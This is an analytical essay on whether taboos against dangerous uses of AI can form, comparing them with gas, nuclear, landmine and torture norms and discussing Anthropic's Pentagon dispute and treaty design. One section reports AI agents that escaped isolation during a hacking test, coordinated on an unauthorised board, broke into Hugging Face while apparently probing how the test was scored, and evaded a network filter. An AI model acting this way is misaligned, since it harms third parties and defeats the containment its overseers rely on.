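Companies have shown some restraint despite the temptation to sell more. According to CBS News, Anthropic restricts a wide range of biological questions in its newer models, even though drug research is among the most promising uses of AI and some of the people affected are presumably paying customers. But fear of lawsuits, regulation and scandal could produce the same policy without a taboo. Developers of open-weight models face a stronger temptation, because a rule against release would threaten their whole business. They have kept releasing more capable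 models.

There has been little condemnation so far. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries in its five cases. That was fair to people whose intentions it couldn't establish, but it meant nobody in particular could be disgraced. The operator of the intermediary platform soon regained access under new identities. Guerra's team found that people could cheaply remove safeguards from several widely available models. There is little sign that any government treated this as a scandal for the companies that released them.

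## Who creates the stigma, and does it take a disaster?

Open-weight models may have largely escaped condemnation because none of them has yet caused a disaster. On this view a taboo needs a formative horror, and AI has not had its Hiroshima:

1. People come to see a use of technology as wrong in itself only after it has done something horrible.
2. No use of AI has yet done anything horrible enough.
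3. So no taboo on a use of AI will form until there is a disaster.

Some analysts think governments behave similarly. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House study arguing that meaningful global coordination on AI will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where it can build on existing institutions. If so, campaigners can do little now except prepare for the aftermath of such a crisis.

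### Does a taboo need victims?

Blinding lasers are the clearest counterexample to the argument that stigma requires a disaster, because the campaign against them had no victims to show. It did draw on the older horror of gas, but campaigners against some uses of AI can draw on old horrors too, which greatly weakens the argument. Someone who objects to AI control of nuclear launch, for example, can point to Hiroshima to show what the AI might start.

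The history of gas supports both sides, since the first ban came before the horrors of Ypres and the broader one came after them.

Nuclear weapons best fit the argument that stigma takes a disaster, since the victims came before the stigma. Yet most Americans approved of the bombings at the time. Opinion changed partly because people heard from the victims. In August 1946 *The New Yorker* gave a whole issue to John Hersey's account of six survivors of Hiroshima. Firebombs had killed on a similar scale in Tokyo but never acquired a comparable stigma. People who were horrified in 1945 could have blamed the atomic bomb, the bombing of cities or war in general, so somebody had to persuade them to blame the atomic bomb in particular.

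Many disasters lead to regulation but no taboo. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. Lawsuits and new safety rules followed, but hardly anyone concluded that making pesticides was shameful. Iraq was gassing Iranian soldiers that same year, and governments treated that as a breach of the Geneva Protocol, though their response was weak. Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Governments tightened the testing of new drugs, and doctors later prescribed thalidomide for leprosy and a cancer of the bone marrow.

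How people respond to a disaster seems to depend on whether anyone meant to cause the harm and whether people want the activity to continue. An accident in a useful AI system would therefore probably lead to stricter testing. A massacre by drones sent to hunt people would be more likely to make that use of AI disgraceful, particularly if campaigners had already given the public a name for it.

### Harm that is hard to picture

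Even a deliberate massacre might not look like an AI disaster. A photograph of the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia shows a drone strike like many others in the war. If a terrorist spread a disease with a chatbot's help, the pictures would show hospital wards, and the public might learn about the chatbot months later from a court file. AI has no image that people recognise and fear as they did the gas mask, the gas cloud and the mushroom cloud.

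An essay on the blog Duck of Minerva describes how campaigners against autonomous weapons have worked without statistics, survivors or photographs. They compare the weapons to existing systems such as air defences, and use films such as *Slaughterbots* to make an imagined attack vivid. The UN's disarmament research institute has run tabletop exercises in which officials consider which uses would be problematic. According to the essay, science fiction can also backfire, because it makes the weapons seem far off, which suits governments that want to wait for more evidence.

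People can apparently find a use of AI appalling without having seen it. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI. Each participant rated twelve of them on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons received the lowest average rating, 1.31. About 94 percent of those who rated it called it risky, 64 percent thought it reduced accountability and 62 percent called it unnatural. Only 8 percent thought it would benefit anyone.

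The researchers also estimated how well such judgments predict acceptability. In their model for organisations' uses of AI, if the share of people who saw AI control of nuclear launch as risky fell from 94 to 20 percent, its acceptability rating would rise by only about 1.2 points, to roughly 2.5, still well below the neutral score of 4. But the model compares different uses, so it can't show what would happen if people came to see one of them as safer. In Smetana's experiment on autonomous weapons, coming to see the weapons as safer did change people's minds.

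The survey is good evidence that the public can single out a use of AI before any disaster. It is weaker evidence of a taboo, because people can disapprove of something on a questionnaire without giving anything up.

### When AI agents broke into other people's computers

One of the real shocks of 2026 came between 11 and 13 July, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world while OpenAI tested their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

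The attack was not an isolated case. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had admitted its models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

The companies responded by halting some of their own work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around a network filter, OpenAI paused more of its work on its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

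American politicians mostly turned to investigation and oversight. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Axios reported. At the end of September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". There is little evidence about the wider public. The New York City Council heard warnings from AI company insiders in October, but a hearing is weak evidence of what most people think.

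These measures respond to the break-ins as failures of containment and don't stigmatize any use of AI. The response is more like the one to the Bhopal chemical leak than the one to gas attacks. Companies still train agents to find weaknesses in software, a skill that defenders also need.

However, this is a weak test of the disaster argument. Nobody is known to have died, and no person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so there was no villain. People might react very differently if someone deliberately sent 700 agents to shut down hospitals. People may also get used to a steady increase in AI incidents more easily than to one shock. Schwab and colleagues note that a public database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before.

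The pauses also show that companies can hold back without a taboo, even at considerable expense. But a company can lift a pause once it is satisfied with its safeguards, while a taboo would make it hesitate even then.

### Campaigners, scientists and churches

Somebody has to tell the public what to condemn. The broadest recent attempt is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. Its lead organisers came from The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety. It asks governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It has been signed by over 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent people, including eleven former heads of state and ministers, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer.

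No such agreement was in sight by late November 2026. The CCW conference had left open until 2028 whether an instrument on autonomous weapons should be binding, and Trump and Xi had not put their understanding on military AI in writing.

The call's breadth may be part of the difficulty. Its examples of forbidden uses include AI control of nuclear launch, killing without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, impersonating humans and superhuman persuasion. The campaign doesn't formally endorse any of them, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This makes the call easy to sign, but leaves signatories with no specific act they would be ashamed to commit. By contrast, the campaign against blinding lasers asked governments to give up a single type of weapon. A general call may still be useful if it leads to narrower campaigns, and its organisers can argue that governments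 need to accept the idea of red lines before they can agree on specific ones.

Scientists have obvious authority to say what a technology might do. The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, calls on developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross red lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. It also calls on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. These demands are useful, but they treat crossing a red line as an engineering failure, whereas the scientists who predicted in 1945 that the public might turn against the atomic bomb were thinking about disgust.

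Churches can more easily call an act wrong in itself, without waiting for evidence that it works badly. They also have members in countries whose governments ignore campaigners. But their record on weapons is mixed. In 1139 a church council condemned the use of crossbows against Christians, and Christian armies kept using them.

Employees have a different kind of power, because a company can't easily build a system if its engineers refuse. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the programme with other companies, and Google dropped its promise in 2025. The protest changed one company's conduct for several years, but it did not stigmatise the work elsewhere.

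### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The most direct confrontation over limits on military AI began in February 2026, when Claude was already in use on classified American systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian account, cites Al Jazeera as saying that American forces had reportedly used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic, Claude's developer, refused to drop two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans.

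In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic lost its military contracts, and other contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon made two designations under different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that one designation violated the company's right to free speech, because officials had wanted to make a public example of the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, explains the difference. The law in the California case focuses on adversaries who might sabotage a system, while the one in the Washington case covers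 "any person" able to disrupt or manipulate the technology.

The majority of judges on a federal court in Washington had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They held that the supply chain risk label depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

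On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its work.

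The dispute resembles the early history of the atomic bomb in one respect, which is that the objectors had to justify themselves. Few people in 1945 doubted that the United States should use the bomb, and those who did had to defend their doubts. In 2026 the company that refused to help with fully autonomous weapons had to explain itself in court, and the government tried to stigmatize the refusal.

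Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and a group of Catholic theologians both backed Anthropic and urged the court to rehear the case. The theologians argued that the company's position conformed with Catholic teaching. Theologians rarely get involved in procurement disputes, so their support suggests that some people outside the industry saw a moral question in this one.

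But Anthropic's own objection to autonomous weapons was partly practical. The company argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. That part of the objection would no longer apply if models became reliable enough.

### Can one supplier's refusal spread?

A supplier's refusal restrains a government only if no other supplier will provide the same thing. OpenAI announced its own agreement to serve the Pentagon's classified networks at the end of February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. A competitor can therefore take over the work while endorsing much of the same norm. Whether the norm then restrains anyone depends on whether the supplier can still refuse an order that a government lawyer considers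 legal.

The Pentagon was evidently able to replace Claude, though switching was inconvenient and took time. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

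The punishment could also discourage other companies. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that figure. But its Nasdaq listing on 19 November was one of the largest in history, according to Adevărul. A company with many civilian customers can survive a break with the Pentagon, but one that depends on military contracts probably can't afford one.

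Refusals are more likely to spread when several companies refuse together and none gives up much. In 1997, seventeen American companies, including Motorola, told Human Rights Watch that they would stop making parts for landmines. The campaign against landmines had already made them shameful, and the parts were a trivial share of Motorola's business. In 2026, no campaign had made military AI shameful, and military work was more than a trivial share of AI companies' business.

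### Is disapproval of AI in general any help?

Many Americans already object to AI on moral grounds, which could look like the start of a taboo. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, examines these objections in four studies. To moralize something is to treat it as a matter of right and wrong instead of a practical choice.

The researchers first looked for moral language in 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. A summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* reports that AI ranked at a level comparable to or slightly above genetically modified food and vaccines. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. This counts against the argument that stigma takes a disaster, since a popular product seems to have been enough to start a moral debate. But headlines only show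 how journalists write, and moral language can include praise as well as condemnation.

The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several applications, including AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6 and 44 percent opposed each application outright. Most of these opponents showed three signs of moral conviction: they would object no matter how good the results were, how few people used the application, or where it was used. If "most" means more than half, such people could be as few as 3 percent of the public for the least opposed application and 22 percent for the most opposed. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Michael Inzlicht, who supervises Oldemburgo de Mello's research, stresses that they are a minority.

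In the last study, the researchers invited earlier participants back after 75 or 573 days and gave them a task in which using AI would help them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used it 42 percent less. So the objections were strong enough to affect people's behaviour long afterwards, even when acting on them put them at a disadvantage.

These people were avoiding AI in general, though their behaviour looks like restraint under temptation. The surveys found that a single underlying attitude best explained opinions about all the applications. Someone who considered AI art wrong was also likely to consider a legal chatbot wrong. A taboo has to separate one act from similar acts, as "no gas" separated gas from high explosive, but people tended to judge the AI applications alike.

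Objections to AI in general could even make a taboo against a specific use harder to establish. If the same people condemn AI pictures and AI control of nuclear launch, a military commander can dismiss both complaints as a dislike of computers. Disapproval of AI in general may also fade as people use it more. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI tended to accept more uses of it, although they may have used it more because they already liked it.

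A general fear of a technology can sometimes support a rule against one use of it. Opponents of digging canals with nuclear explosives benefited from the fear of everything nuclear, and their success kept the line around nuclear weapons clear. But countries could easily do without nuclear canals, whereas few people will give up translation, medical scans and search engines to strengthen a norm about drones. They would have to learn to find one use of AI disgraceful while relying on many others, much as they drink chlorinated water and condemn chlorine as a weapon.

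## What wears such norms down, and whether a treaty is needed

Stigmas can fade, and a norm against some use of AI could weaken in four ways. A government may break the norm and deny it, claim that the norm doesn't cover what it did, or reject the norm openly. Or officials may allow a series of small exceptions, each too minor to argue over, until little of the norm is left.

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle ends when people have internalized a norm, so it doesn't describe how norms wear down. *Death to Norms* (2012), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, remarks that scholars have studied how norms begin much more than how they collapse.

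### Which disputes do harm

Arguing about a norm doesn't always weaken it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2018), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, distinguish disputes over whether a norm applies to a situation from disputes over whether it is valid. Suppose states have agreed that machines may not choose people to kill, and a warship's automatic defences shoot down an aircraft with a pilot inside. If governments argue over whether the target was the aircraft or the pilot, they all accept the rule, and their answer may clarify it. If one of them says there is nothing wrong with a machine killing a pilot, it is disputing whether the rule is valid.

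A later book, *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023), found that norms tend to weaken when challengers contest their core claims but stay robust when challengers contest only their application, as long as that dispute doesn't become permanent. This condition matters because a rule gives little guidance if nobody ever agrees on what it covers. In the book's contemporary cases, whether challengers went on to attack the norm itself depended partly on how fair people thought international institutions were. In its historical cases, the challengers' power mattered more.

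### Gas in Syria and Ukraine

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, which then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But Syria kept some weapons, and its forces later used chlorine and, in 2017, sarin again. The United States responded with missile strikes in 2017 and 2018, the second time with Britain and France.

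President Assad's government always denied using gas, and Russia supported its denials. Neither claimed that a government may gas its enemies. They were disputing the facts, which left the norm's validity alone. In December 2024, the month Assad fell, the UN General Assembly condemned chemical attacks in Syria and elsewhere by 161 votes to 9, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. The new Syrian government has cooperated with inspectors. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, in its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026 and the return of Syria's rights as a member. (The OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the Convention.)

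So the norm survived, but for several years it did not protect Syrians. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction helps predict whether people will still believe in a rule after a breach, but it is less useful for predicting how many people the breaches will harm.

The war in Ukraine strains the ban in a different way, because the gas is mostly mild and its alleged use is routine. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used munitions with tear gas or other toxic chemicals. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* reports that OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed tear gas in samples from a trench where, Ukraine says, a Russian drone dropped a grenade in September 2024. According to Western intelligence, Russian troops use the gas to drive soldiers into the open and then shoot them.

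Russia still appeals to the ban on chemical weapons that other countries accuse it of breaking. On 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using chemical weapons. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy said Ukraine's 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. He also accused Ukraine of using chemicals itself. TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis* notes that Russia had asked the OPCW for help under the Chemical Weapons Convention in July 2025.

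The laboratories established what was in the trench, but not who put it there. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, and said the norm was under more pressure than at any time since states signed the Convention. That may be right, even though nobody defends using gas. If thousands of soldiers on both sides get used to tear gas in the trenches, they may come to see it as an ordinary weapon, whatever their diplomats say. A soldier who smells gas can't be sure it is only tear gas, which is one reason for banning the mild kinds too.

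### Redefining torture

The American treatment of prisoners after the September 11 attacks shows how a government can weaken a norm while claiming to respect it. McKeown argues in *Norm regress* that senior members of the Bush administration were "norm revisionists" who tried to reshape the prohibition on torture. He adds a stage to Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle of norms, in which a norm regresses.

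*The lawyers' war* describes how officials built a legal framework to support practices such as waterboarding, in which interrogators make a prisoner feel that he is drowning. The administration did this without announcing that torture was acceptable. A Justice Department memo of August 2002 argued that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. Under that definition, interrogators could inflict a great deal of pain on a prisoner and still deny torturing anyone.

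This dispute challenged the core of the norm, though it seemed to be only about how to apply it, which should have been fairly harmless. American military commissions had punished Japanese soldiers for a similar water torture after the Second World War. A new reading challenges a norm's core when it permits something everyone used to regard as a typical breach, even if the lawyer who wrote it says he is only interpreting the norm.

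The torture ban also had a treaty, the 1984 Convention against Torture. It allows no exceptions, even in war, but it defines torture by "severe" pain, which is a matter of degree. *American Torture from the Philippines to Iraq*, a study of a century of American wars, finds that this vagueness lets interrogators portray what they do as something milder. It also finds that the norm can attract people to torture, because they assume that a method so widely condemned must work. Campaigners against autonomous weapons take a similar risk when they describe the weapons as terrifyingly effective.

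"Human control" would be just as easy to redefine. A lawyer could argue that a person who has ten seconds to cancel an attack is in control of it, without ever saying that machines may decide to kill.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it on 27 December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in January and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the treaty on cluster munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so.

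The departing governments gave their reasons openly. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, four of the five said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" against the threat from Russia. They also promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war. They thought doing without mines had become too dangerous, but none of them claimed that mines were harmless. A risk that a country accepts in peacetime may therefore become unacceptable when a neighbour goes to war.

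Ukraine, still a member, said in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Ukraine has been using and producing mines, some of them 3D-printed or dropped from drones. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million, and Finland plans to begin making a million in 2028.

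The treaty's other members responded mildly. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes a December 2025 meeting where they expressed "regret" over the withdrawals and rejected Ukraine's suspension of the treaty. New Zealand, speaking for itself and four other countries, complained that the final text was too weak. Some delegations acknowledged the departing states' fears, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought those states had broken a taboo.

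Stohl, in *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*, calls the five withdrawals an erosion of a 30-year global norm. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that they "do not define the treaty", which still has 162 members and recently gained Lebanon. That membership is only partly reassuring, because the five that left were among the countries with the strongest reasons to want mines, and a norm that holds only among countries with little use for a weapon doesn't restrain much. MAG, a mine-clearing charity, has asked the five to keep to the treaty's norms anyway. Whether they lay mines in peacetime will be a better test of the norm's strength than their departure.

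### A company's promise to pause

Promises by AI companies are newer and much easier to withdraw. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out the safeguards required for each level of dangerous ability in its models. The company promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

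Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It couldn't tell whether its models had crossed some of the thresholds. They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which didn't prove that they were dangerous, and by the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

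This last argument holds only if a careful company makes its rivals noticeably safer by staying in the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is 4.9 percent. If the careful company pauses, the chance falls to 3.9 percent, so pausing alone does some good. But if the other four then lose that company's research and example, and their risk rises to 1.25 percent each, the total is back at 4.9 percent. A careful company might make its rivals that much safer, but any company in the race would like to believe that it does.

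Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he once believed, and says the aim was never to get responsible companies to slow down on their own. He also thought the old policy distorted the company's assessments of risk. Staff have a reason not to declare a model dangerous if doing so would force their company to stop work.

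Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the old policy already allowed weaker safeguards if competitors didn't match them. But many people took the promise as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. Williams and Freund fear that other developers will use the change as an excuse, though on balance they prefer honesty to a promise nobody would keep. The blogger thezvi is harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made future coordination harder, but he credits it for admitting the change in advance.

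Anthropic had also loosened the policy in smaller steps. According to the policy's changelog, it doubled the interval between full evaluations from three months to six in October 2024. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance, and in May it narrowed the range of insiders its security measures had to stop. It published a reason for each change, and some of the reasons were good. But anyone who objected only to large changes would have found little to object to before February 2026.

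Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons regardless of what its competitors do, and says it was able to introduce them at reasonable cost. It will delay more advanced models only in some situations, such as when it has a significant lead or its competitors also have strong safeguards. Competition thus weakened the promise to delay models, which was more expensive to keep than the promise to maintain existing safeguards.

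The company also refused to drop its limits on military use the same month, despite serious consequences. thezvi sees more hope in a company that takes a stand now than in one that promises to do so later. A promise about the future is easy to make, and the people who made it may find good reasons to revise it before keeping it requires any sacrifice.

### The argument over treaties

If companies and governments can withdraw their promises so easily, a treaty looks like the obvious remedy. The case for one is:

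1. Norms weaken when people can redefine them, when nobody can establish a breach, and when leaving costs nothing.
2. A treaty can provide precise wording, investigators and a cost of leaving.
3. So a norm with a treaty behind it will last longer.

Tear gas is good evidence that treaties need precise wording. American forces used it in Vietnam to drive enemy soldiers out of tunnels, and their government argued that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 didn't cover it. The Chemical Weapons Convention settled that dispute by expressly forbidding riot-control agents "as a method of warfare". Russia is a member, so when it is accused of using tear gas in Ukraine, it can hardly repeat the American argument and has to deny using the gas.

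Investigators have helped too, although politics limits what they can do. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint inquiry that had blamed Syria for sarin attacks. The members of the Convention got around the veto the next year, when a majority voted to let the OPCW identify the culprits itself. If an AI treaty required consensus for such decisions, a single member could block them.

The weakest argument for a treaty is that it is hard to leave. A state that leaves the Mine Ban Treaty must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war is over. This rule is supposed to stop members from leaving when they are most tempted, but it didn't stop Ukraine. It also gives a frightened country a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

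The case against a treaty is:

1. The states with the most to lose will either stay out or insist on weak wording.
2. If the wording is weak, people will treat whatever it leaves out as permitted.
3. Nuclear weapons have gone unused since 1945 without a treaty that binds their owners.
4. So a treaty is unnecessary, and a bad one may do harm.

The first premise fits the talks on autonomous weapons, where a few governments weakened the text in the last hours. The second is only partly right. Germany did exploit the gap in the 1899 declaration on gas shells, but governments later closed it because they already had a declaration to improve.

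Landmines also support the third premise, because the danger a country faces evidently predicts its conduct better than whether it signed the treaty. The United States never joined, and its policy has changed from one president to the next, most recently in December 2025, when the defence secretary removed geographic limits on using mines. Yet Abramson reports that in all that time it used the banned mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. Ukraine used them despite having joined the treaty.

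Nuclear weapons are a poor guide to AI because outsiders can identify a nuclear explosion without an inspection. They are unlikely to get the records that would show whether a person chose a drone's target without some agreement. A treaty would therefore help most with the uses that are hardest to see, but states are also least willing to accept inspection of those uses.

### Between a promise and a treaty

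Governments have other ways to make a norm firmer, and some are much quicker than a treaty.

| Form | Example | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel declarations | In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents each announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons | Either government, at once |
| Military manuals | The American army's manual on interrogation | The army, unless a law prevents it |
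| National law | California's SB 53, on advanced AI | The legislature |
| Procurement rules | The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons before development | The ministry |

Parallel declarations are the best fit for a norm against AI control of nuclear launch. Few states are involved, most have already made similar statements, and no state has to wait for another's parliament to ratify a treaty. But nobody checks whether states keep to them. Western governments later accused Russia of not fully carrying out the nuclear cuts it had announced this way in the early 1990s.

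These forms are stronger together. In 2009 President Obama ordered American interrogators to use only the methods in the army's manual, and in 2015 Congress made that rule law. Donald Trump promised during the 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding but did not do so as president. His defence secretary's opposition was probably one reason, but he would also have had to get around the law.

Voluntary policies can also become law. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks in legislation. The laws still apply if a company changes its mind, but they let the company decide much of what its framework says. A developer may have to publish a framework without having to promise ever to pause.

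Procurement can strengthen or weaken a norm, depending on what the buyer wants. An army that won't buy weapons designed to hunt people gives manufacturers little reason to develop them. But in 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power to punish a supplier for setting limits.

### Fixed lines and fast technology

Any rule about what AI can do may soon be out of date. If only the most advanced model crosses a threshold this year, a free one may cross it in two years, and existing lists of dangerous methods may omit a new one. Anthropic now considers it "overly rigid" to specify in advance the exact controls that future models will need.

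The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this problem by separating the ban from its lists of chemicals. The ban depends on a chemical's purpose, so it covers even chemicals nobody has invented yet. Inspectors use the lists to know what to look for, and members can update them through a simpler procedure than amending the ban requires. When Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok in England in 2018, the attack was already illegal under the ban, and members added that family of chemicals to the lists the following year.

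An AI rule could be built the same way. Its core might bar developers from giving strangers serious help with biological weapons, or bar anyone from letting machines choose people to kill. Technical annexes would specify how to test a model or what records a drone must keep, and experts could revise them every year. The Convention's reviews happen only every five years, which would be far too slow for AI.

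Frequent review has its own danger, because it regularly lets opponents reopen the whole question. It therefore matters a great deal whether a ban lapses or stays in force when its members can't agree. The 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons expired after five years, and in 1907 France, Germany and Italy opposed renewing it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was also temporary at first, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Their review conference failed again in May 2026, but the treaty remained in force.
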